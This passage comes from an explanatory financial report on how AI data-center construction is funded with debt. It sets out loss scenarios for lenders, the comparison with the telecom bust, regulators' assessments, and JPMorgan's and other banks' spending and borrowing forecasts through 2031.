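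The company would also write down the data centers, reducing their value in its accounts. A write-down lowers reported profit but uses no cash, and it isn't a default. Bondholders could still lose money if the company's credit rating fell and they had to sell before their bonds matured.

The research firm Gartner estimates that more than $4 trillion of AI infrastructure could be at risk of write-downs by the end of 2032 if companies keep investing at the current pace, Mills reported. Gartner forecasts $7 trillion of spending through 2030 and at most $3.6 trillion of related revenue.

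That comparison makes repayment look harder than it is by leaving out later revenue, since data centers that open in 2030 will earn most of theirs after that year. But it also counts revenue rather than profit, which makes repayment look easier. If the $3.6 trillion covers five years, it averages $720 billion a year, less than the roughly $890 billion a year that JPMorgan's test would require for a $7 trillion buildout.

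### When a project loses its tenant

Project lenders have no profitable parent company to rely on, so they can lose money much sooner. Suppose a data center cost $1 billion. Its owner put in $150 million, a junior lender lent $150 million and senior lenders lent $700 million. Then the tenant goes bankrupt, and the lenders sell the building.

| Sale price | Owner loses | Junior lender loses | Senior lenders lose |
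|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million | $100 million | nothing | nothing |
| $800 million | $150 million | $50 million | nothing |
| $600 million | $150 million | $150 million | $100 million |
| $400 million | $150 million | $150 million | $300 million |

A new tenant may not pay enough rent to cover the debt. Repaying the $850 million over 15 years at 6 percent interest takes about $88 million a year. If the first tenant's rent left $100 million a year after running costs and the next tenant's leaves only $60 million, the project falls $28 million short each year.

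The junior lender is often a private credit fund, which may have borrowed some of its money from a bank. If a fund made the $150 million loan with $100 million from its investors and $50 million from a bank, the investors would absorb the first $100 million of losses before the bank lost anything. A fund with many loans could cover one failure with income from the others, but not if those borrowers depended on the same AI lab.

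Private credit investors were already nervous in the spring. Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR had all limited withdrawals from some of their funds, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. These limits save a fund from having to sell its loans cheaply, but they also delay investors' access to their money and leave less for new loans.

Insurers and bond funds hold much of the senior debt. If an insurer loses money on a bond, it still owes its customers their annuities, so its own capital covers the loss first. A bond fund has no capital of its own to absorb losses, so when its bonds fall in price, its shares lose value the same day and the savers who own them bear the whole loss.

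Banks are most exposed while a data center is under construction, before bonds replace their loans. In October, about $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data center campus entered what Mills called "stressed territory". If the banks had to sell the loans for 90 cents on the dollar, they would lose $1.8 billion. Around the same time, Jamie Dimon confirmed that JPMorgan was tightening its lending.

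A project with a good tenant can also get into trouble if its construction loan comes due when few investors are buying bonds. Global sales of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Hyperscalers were selling large amounts of debt again within weeks, but a small developer that needed to refinance in September might have had to pay far more to borrow or hand the building to its lenders.

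Investors have demanded much higher returns on some of CoreWeave's debt than on the rest. According to Rike and Buchanan's *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (2026), about 96 percent of the company's debt costs around 7 percent, because most of its customers have top credit ratings. Buyers of its ordinary bonds, which have no claim on particular chips or contracts, were asking for 15 to 16 percent. At a yield of 15 percent, the 9.75 percent notes that CoreWeave sold in April would be worth about 83 cents on the dollar.

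Gartner predicts that more than 80 percent of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. Larger companies will probably buy some of them, and in those cases lenders could get all their money back.

### How close is the telecom comparison?

Lenders can lose money even when the technology they finance succeeds. PIMCO notes that internet traffic kept growing after the telecom boom of the late 1990s, but companies had built fiber networks for demand that arrived much later than they projected. Equipment makers had also lent to their own customers, which made demand look stronger than it was. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest network owners, went bankrupt in 2002.

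AI companies' debt looks safer so far than telecom companies' debt did. Hyperscalers have increased their share of the credit market less than telecom companies did, and PIMCO expects their capital spending to use a smaller share of their operating cash flow. But relative to the assets they started with, their spending is set to grow faster than telecom companies' spending did.

These comparisons cover only the hyperscalers. Project companies that borrow 85 percent of their costs, and neoclouds that have to pay 15 percent interest, are much more like the telecom companies that failed.

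AWS and Google Cloud together made almost $29 billion in operating income in the third quarter, while OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue. A collapse like the telecom bust would probably start with companies like OpenAI and reach the hyperscalers through canceled orders.

Data centers also show little sign of unused capacity. Much of the new fiber sat idle for years after the telecom bust, but in 2026 computing was so scarce that Anthropic paid significantly more for short-term capacity than for its long-term contracts, enough to push it into an operating loss. This is good evidence that today's data centers are full, but weaker evidence that data centers will be full in 2029, when many more will be open.

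If companies build too much, chips will be a worse asset to hold than fiber was. Idle fiber was still useful when demand caught up, but a chip that sits idle for five years may be close to worthless, so its lender can't recover much by waiting. But a glut of chips should end sooner than the fiber glut did, because owners can stop replacing the old ones.

### What financial authorities have concluded

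Official assessments in 2026 described AI debt as a growing risk but not an immediate threat to the financial system. In April, the IMF warned that a long war in the Middle East could slow AI investment sharply and hurt companies that depend on circular financing. It called the effect on financial stability "modest currently" and thought trouble in private credit would probably stay contained, although more defaults could spread doubts about corporate debt in general.

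The Bank of England was more worried about how AI companies borrow. In December 2025, its officials said that closer links between these companies and credit markets could increase losses on loans if share prices fell, according to City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets*. By July 2026, they were describing the companies' debt as increasingly complex and opaque, Taaffe-Maguire (2026) reported in *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*. They also saw "uncertainty over the scale and timing of future productivity gains", a doubt that also applies to JPMorgan's revenue test.

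The Bank of England found that weaknesses in credit markets, including private credit, had persisted or worsened since December, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). It still considered the UK financial system resilient.

Both assessments are now somewhat dated. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) uses data up to 25 June, before S&P cut Oracle's rating and before investors demanded 15 percent from CoreWeave.

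The main reply to these warnings is that the largest borrowers have little debt for their size. For this reason, PIMCO considers the AI boom more disciplined and much easier to finance than the telecom boom was. The argument is strong for Alphabet or Microsoft, whose bondholders would probably be repaid even if AI revenue fell short of expectations for years. It applies much less to the developers, neoclouds and project companies that would owe much of the $4.1 trillion.

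## How does the estimate compare with other forecasts and with JPMorgan's later one?

In late November 2026, JPMorgan's strategists forecast that AI data centers would cost $7 trillion between 2027 and 2031. They expected owners to pay $2.9 trillion of that, which leaves about $4.1 trillion to borrow, the same as in the June estimate. Other forecasters' totals range from $2.9 trillion to more than $10 trillion, mostly because the forecasts cover different years and companies. Banks also disagree about whether the hyperscalers will borrow more or less in 2027 than in 2026, and differences in definitions explain only part of that disagreement.

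### The November 2026 forecast

Tarek Hamid and Nathaniel Rosenbaum wrote the new note, according to 东方财富网. They expect companies to build 151 gigawatts of data centers in five years. Neither 东方财富网 nor 中财网 reports a debt total, so the November debt figures in this table come from subtraction.

| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2026–2030 | 2027–2031 |
| Total cost | $5.5 trillion | $7.0 trillion |
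| Owners' money | $1.4 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
| Debt | $4.1 trillion | about $4.1 trillion |
| Debt as share of total | 75% | 59% |

The total rose by $1.5 trillion, and so did the amount the strategists expect owners to pay.

The match between the two debt figures is partly a coincidence, because they cover different five-year periods. JPMorgan expects AI capital spending to almost double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, so spending in 2026 is probably around $750 billion. Five years at $1.4 trillion come to $7 trillion, which fits the bank's view that growth will largely stop after 2027. On that path, companies would spend about $6.35 trillion from 2026 to 2030. About $0.85 trillion of the increase since June is therefore a higher forecast for the same years. The other $0.65 trillion comes from replacing 2026 with 2031, when spending would be much higher.

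Debt over the period covered by the June estimate would be slightly lower than the $4.1 trillion JPMorgan projected then. Borrowing 59 percent of the $5.6 trillion for 2027 to 2030 would mean $3.3 trillion of debt. Bank of America's figures, reported by MarketWatch, imply that AI companies will raise about $520 billion in credit markets in 2026. That brings the total to $3.8 trillion, even though the buildout would cost more than the one in the June note.

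### Why owners are expected to pay more

The strategists' reason is that debt markets are nearing their limit, 中财网 reported. In August, JPMorgan had blamed the weakness of AI bonds on investors asking for better prices, and thought the hyperscalers could issue another $1.7 trillion. In September, Stephanie Aliaga of JPMorgan's asset management arm still said that worries about a shortage of buyers were exaggerated, according to 金融界.

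These views conflict less than they seem to if the August figure is the amount of bonds investors will eventually own and the November remark is about how much they can buy in a year. The strategists expect $450 billion of high-grade AI bonds in 2027. At that pace, companies would use up $1.7 trillion of room in less than four years, or somewhat longer if other companies sell part of the $450 billion. But the tone did change after many buyers had lost money on AI bonds.

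The strategists had allowed for this in their June note, writing that hyperscalers could turn to operating cash flow or the stock market once interest rates became less attractive, 金融界 reported. By October, rates had risen a lot.

The November split is also easier to believe. The June estimate had only $200 billion a year coming from internal cash flow. Owners' money now averages $580 billion a year, most of it from cash flow. That is close to the $500 billion a year that hyperscalers were already putting into capital spending from their own income in November 2025.

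The buildout would still need a lot of money from private lenders. For 2027, the strategists expect $65 billion of leveraged finance and $25 billion to $35 billion of structured products on top of the high-grade bonds, for a total of about $545 billion. If borrowing averages $820 billion a year, other lenders would have to provide roughly $275 billion, almost the same as the $280 billion a year of alternative capital in June's plan. Under the new forecast, the larger buildout therefore puts no extra burden on the debt markets, but it probably still depends on alternative capital, the least certain part of the original plan.

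### Will spending level off in 2028?

Hamid and Rosenbaum expect capital spending to level off in early 2028. If it does, borrowing for new projects should stop growing before then, because developers raise much of their money before they build. A large part of what they borrow in 2027 will therefore pay for work in 2028.

Bond investors could more easily predict how much new debt was coming. But 中财网 reported that the strategists couldn't tell how markets would react to a quarter in which companies forecast no growth in spending. Shareholders have paid for years of expected growth, and a fall in share prices would make the equity part of the plan more expensive.

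Other forecasters also expect a slowdown in 2028 but disagree about how sharp it will be. Morgan Stanley expects growth in cloud companies' capital spending to drop to 12 percent that year, according to 东方财富网. Vicky Redwood of the research firm Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10 percent and take 0.1 percentage points off US economic growth. Applying these rates to JPMorgan's $1.4 trillion gives 2028 spending of about $1.57 trillion and $1.26 trillion. If 59 percent of that spending is borrowed, the difference is about $180 billion of debt in one year.

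There are early signs of caution in China too. Alibaba has said it may lower its target of building more than 20 gigawatts of data centers worldwide, and Tencent is considering how to get more from its AI spending in 2028.

Bank of America seems to expect much faster growth. According to Mark (2026), in *Hyperscaler debt issuance in 2026 is almost 70% of Treasury Bond Issuance*, the bank forecasts that data center spending will more than double to $2.1 trillion by 2028, about 50% more than JPMorgan's plateau. Some of the gap may exist because the banks count different kinds of spending. Bank of America probably starts from a higher number, since $2.1 trillion would be nearly three times JPMorgan's implied figure for 2026.

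JPMorgan is optimistic about AI in its *2027 Outlook*, published on 2 December. The bank thinks the "supercycle" is far from over and expects the S&P 500 to end 2027 at 8,200, according to 东方财富网's *摩根大通2027年展望* (2026). It sees excessive tightening by central banks as the biggest risk to markets, and expects the US Federal Reserve to raise interest rates three times by March, to between 4.5 and 4.75 percent. Because AI construction now relies on capital markets, higher rates could hurt company profits, asset prices and the supply of credit all at once.

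JPMorgan's economists, led by Michael Feroli, expect a "benign" slowdown in AI spending in 2027 and don't think it would cause a recession by itself, according to 金融界's *摩根大通等机构预计2027年美国GDP增速放缓至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资增速预计趋缓* (2026). This seems to conflict with the strategists' forecast that spending will almost double that year. The economists are forecasting US growth and may be adjusting investment for inflation, while the strategists count companies' spending worldwide.

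### How far apart are the outside forecasts?

The best-known early estimates date from 2025. In April, the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that AI data centers would cost $5.2 trillion worldwide through 2030, and that data centers for ordinary computing would cost another $1.5 trillion. In July, Morgan Stanley estimated that all data centers would cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028. It expected hyperscalers to pay $1.4 trillion of this from their cash flow and outside investors to provide the rest, mostly as debt. Fortune (2025) reported that Deutsche Bank expected hyperscalers to spend $4 trillion on AI data centers through 2030.

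For forecasts "through 2030", the averages in the table cover the five years from 2026, unless the forecast starts earlier. The borrowed share for Goldman Sachs is its forecast of hyperscalers' debt divided by its forecast of their capital spending.

| Forecaster | Made in | Years | What it counts | Total ($ trillion) | Average per year ($ trillion) | Borrowed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
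| McKinsey | April 2025 | 2025–2030 | AI data centers worldwide | 5.2 | 0.9 | — |
| Morgan Stanley | July 2025 | 2025–2028 | All data centers worldwide | 2.9 | 0.7 | up to 52% |
| Deutsche Bank | December 2025 | through 2030 | Hyperscalers' AI data centers | 4.0 | 0.8 | — |
| JPMorgan | June 2026 | through 2030 | AI-related spending worldwide | 5.5 | 1.1 | 75% |
| Gartner | 2026 | through 2030 | AI infrastructure | 7.0 | 1.4 | — |
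| Van Nieuwerburgh | 2026 | 2025–2032 | US data centers, including some due after 2032 | 10.3 | 1.3 | — |
| JPMorgan | November 2026 | 2027–2031 | 151 gigawatts of data centers | 7.0 | 1.4 | 59% |
| Goldman Sachs | November 2026 | 2027 only | Hyperscalers' capital spending | 1.2 | 1.2 | 37% |
| Bank of America | October 2026 | 2028 only | Data center spending | 2.1 | 2.1 | — |

Among the forecasts that cover several years, the largest total is more than three times the smallest, but the highest annual average is only twice the lowest. Much of the remaining difference is explained by when the forecasts were made. Those from 2025 average $0.7 trillion to $0.9 trillion a year, and those from 2026 average $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Companies kept raising their spending plans during 2026, and forecasters raised their estimates in response. In mid-2026, PIMCO reported that the consensus forecast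 for the five largest hyperscalers' spending that year had risen to nearly $690 billion, from roughly $480 billion in January.

The forecasts also differ in scope. Deutsche Bank's $4 trillion leaves out neoclouds and independent developers, which JPMorgan includes. McKinsey's total is $6.7 trillion if it includes ordinary data centers as well as AI ones, and that figure may be the source of the estimates "as high as $7 trillion" that Chase mentioned in November 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh's sum is the largest even though it covers only one country, partly because it includes money for sites that won't be finished by 2032.

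Forecasts of physical capacity also differ. JLL, a property services company, expects global data center capacity to grow from 103 to 200 gigawatts by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026). That increase of 97 gigawatts is smaller than the 122 gigawatts in JPMorgan's first estimate for 2026 to 2030, even though JLL's figure isn't limited to AI. At the $46 billion per gigawatt implied by JPMorgan's latest forecast, JLL's extra capacity would cost about $4.5 trillion. If companies borrowed 59 percent of that, they would need $2.6 trillion of debt. Grid connections could limit construction to about JLL's pace, however much lenders are willing to provide.

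Few outside forecasts include a borrowed share, so the June estimate's figure of 75 percent is hard to check. In its funding plan, Morgan Stanley expected companies to raise about $200 billion from corporate bonds over four years, but hyperscalers alone sold $303 billion of bonds in the first 18 months, according to Jackson and Liu. Morgan Stanley also expected private credit to provide four times as much as corporate bonds, whereas JPMorgan's June plan relied most on high-grade bonds.

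### Will hyperscalers borrow more or less in 2027?

Banks disagree about whether borrowing will rise in 2027. JPMorgan expects companies to raise 22 percent more for AI in the high-grade bond market, and Goldman Sachs expects hyperscaler debt to reach $440 billion. But Citi, Barclays and Bank of America expect hyperscalers to borrow less in the US corporate market, according to 中财网.

| Forecaster | What it measures | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
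|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan strategists | Public high-grade bonds for AI, from all companies | $368 billion | $450 billion | +22% |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscaler debt | $296 billion by 5 November | $440 billion | up |
| Jackson and Liu (August) | Hyperscaler bonds | $279 billion | $220–300 billion | −21% to +8% |
| Citi | Hyperscalers' dollar bonds | — | — | down more than 10% |
| Barclays | Hyperscalers' overall supply | — | — | −12.3% |
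| Bank of America | Hyperscaler debt, including loans and commercial paper | — | — | down almost 20% |
| Bank of America | All AI debt raised in credit markets | about $520 billion | $685 billion | +31% |

The forecasts don't all measure the same thing. Bank of America, for example, expects hyperscalers to borrow less but total AI borrowing to rise by nearly a third, with private credit providing almost all of the increase. Instead of selling bonds to build a data center, a hyperscaler could lease one that a private fund has paid for. Its bond sales would then fall while construction and the debt funding it kept growing.

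Currency has a similar effect. If Amazon sells some bonds in euros instead of dollars, Citi's measure falls but a worldwide count of hyperscaler debt stays the same. The usual counts of high-grade supply may also exclude convertible bonds like the one Amazon sold in December.

These differences probably can't explain the whole gap between Goldman and Bank of America. If the hyperscalers borrow $300 billion in 2026, a 20 percent fall would take them to $240 billion, $200 billion less than Goldman expects. In June, JPMorgan forecast that they would sell about $100 billion of bonds outside the United States in all of 2026. Even if Bank of America's count omitted that much foreign borrowing and Goldman's included it, half the gap would remain.

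Goldman's forecast fits better with its view of capital spending. It expects hyperscalers to raise spending by 50 percent in 2027, to $1.2 trillion. With operating cash flow of about $900 billion, they would be $300 billion short before paying dividends or repaying old debt. Borrowing $440 billion would cover all of this. If they borrowed only $240 billion, they would have to sell shares, draw on their savings or spend less. The research firm Entext expects spending to grow by only about 25 percent. From the same starting point, that would bring it to $1 trillion, and borrowing $240 billion would be more than enough.

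Goldman's team, led by Amanda Lynam, also warned that access to markets would be "somewhat uneven across issuers". Alphabet could probably borrow its share in almost any conditions, but Oracle might not be able to.

In its wider forecast, Bank of America expects AI borrowing in credit markets to peak at $685 billion in 2027. If it does, borrowing over the five years from 2027 would total at most $3.4 trillion, about $700 billion less than the $4.1 trillion that JPMorgan's November figures imply. Bank construction loans might explain some of the difference if Bank of America leaves them out.

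### How much weight does JPMorgan's forecast deserve?

JPMorgan has a large commercial interest in AI debt. In April 2026 it led CoreWeave's $5.25 billion sale of notes, according to J.P. Morgan. That sale, the two Abilene loans and Hut 8's bond for Beacon Point total $19.1 billion of financing. John Servidea, one of JPMorgan's senior bankers, calls AI financing "the biggest secular theme in our professional lifetimes". If banks earned, say, half a percent for arranging $4.1 trillion of debt, they would share about $20 billion in fees.

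The research can be accurate and still help sell the bank's services. In November 2025, the strategists wrote that the real question was how to structure deals "to access every capital market", Bloomberg Law reported. That is a fair description of the problem, and JPMorgan's bankers structure such deals for clients.

The rules that separate research analysts from bankers are weak evidence that the analysts are independent in practice. The analysts' warnings are better evidence, because a bank that only wanted to sell more bonds would hardly tell bond buyers that the market was almost full, as the strategists did in November 2026. The bankers have been fairly candid too. Scott Wilcoxen, who runs digital infrastructure banking, said uncertainty about demand makes it hard to plan several years ahead. Servidea didn't think limits on exposure to AI were a huge concern yet, but said clients were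 discussing them.

If the bank's interests had pushed its forecasts up, they should have turned out too high. Its forecasts for 2026 were mostly too low:

| Forecast for 2026 | JPMorgan's figure | What happened, or a later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All US high-grade bond sales | $1.81 trillion (November 2025) | Corporate bond sales passed the pandemic-era record by late October |
| High-grade bonds from technology, media and telecom companies | about $400 billion (November 2025) | JPMorgan expected $540 billion of bonds by August |
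| Hyperscaler bonds | $250 billion (June 2026) | $296 billion of debt by 5 November, on Goldman's count |
| Hyperscaler capital spending | $650 billion (June 2026) | nearly $791 billion, on the August consensus |

The first figure comes from *JPMorgan Sees AI Boom Driving Record $1.8 Trillion Bond Sales in 2026* and the second from Treasury & Risk's *JPMorgan Expects AI Boom to Drive Record Bond Sales Next Year* (2025). The strategists were right that 2026 would beat the 2020 record of $1.76 trillion, and Ehsan reported that companies passed it with two months left in the year. The two bond rows may not compare identical sets of deals, but the errors are too large for small differences in definition to reverse them.

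This record shows that JPMorgan did not exaggerate in 2026, but it is less reassuring about the bank's forecast for 2030. Nearly everyone underestimated spending in 2026, including Goldman, whose forecast for hyperscaler debt was also $250 billion. Forecasters who extend recent trends tend to guess too low while a boom is speeding up and too high when it ends. JPMorgan's five-year figures have also changed quickly. In the year to November 2026, the total rose from $5.1 trillion to $7 trillion, while the borrowed share rose from about 64 percent to 75 percent and then fell to 59 percent.

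Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Citi, Barclays and Deutsche Bank all underwrite corporate debt, as JPMorgan does, so the banks' agreement adds less support than agreement from firms without that business would. Entext and Capital Economics, which don't underwrite debt, are more cautious. Entext expects half as much spending growth in 2027 as Goldman does, and Capital Economics expects spending to fall in 2028, when JPMorgan expects it to hold steady. Two firms are too few to establish a pattern, but both of their forecasts imply less borrowing than JPMorgan's does.
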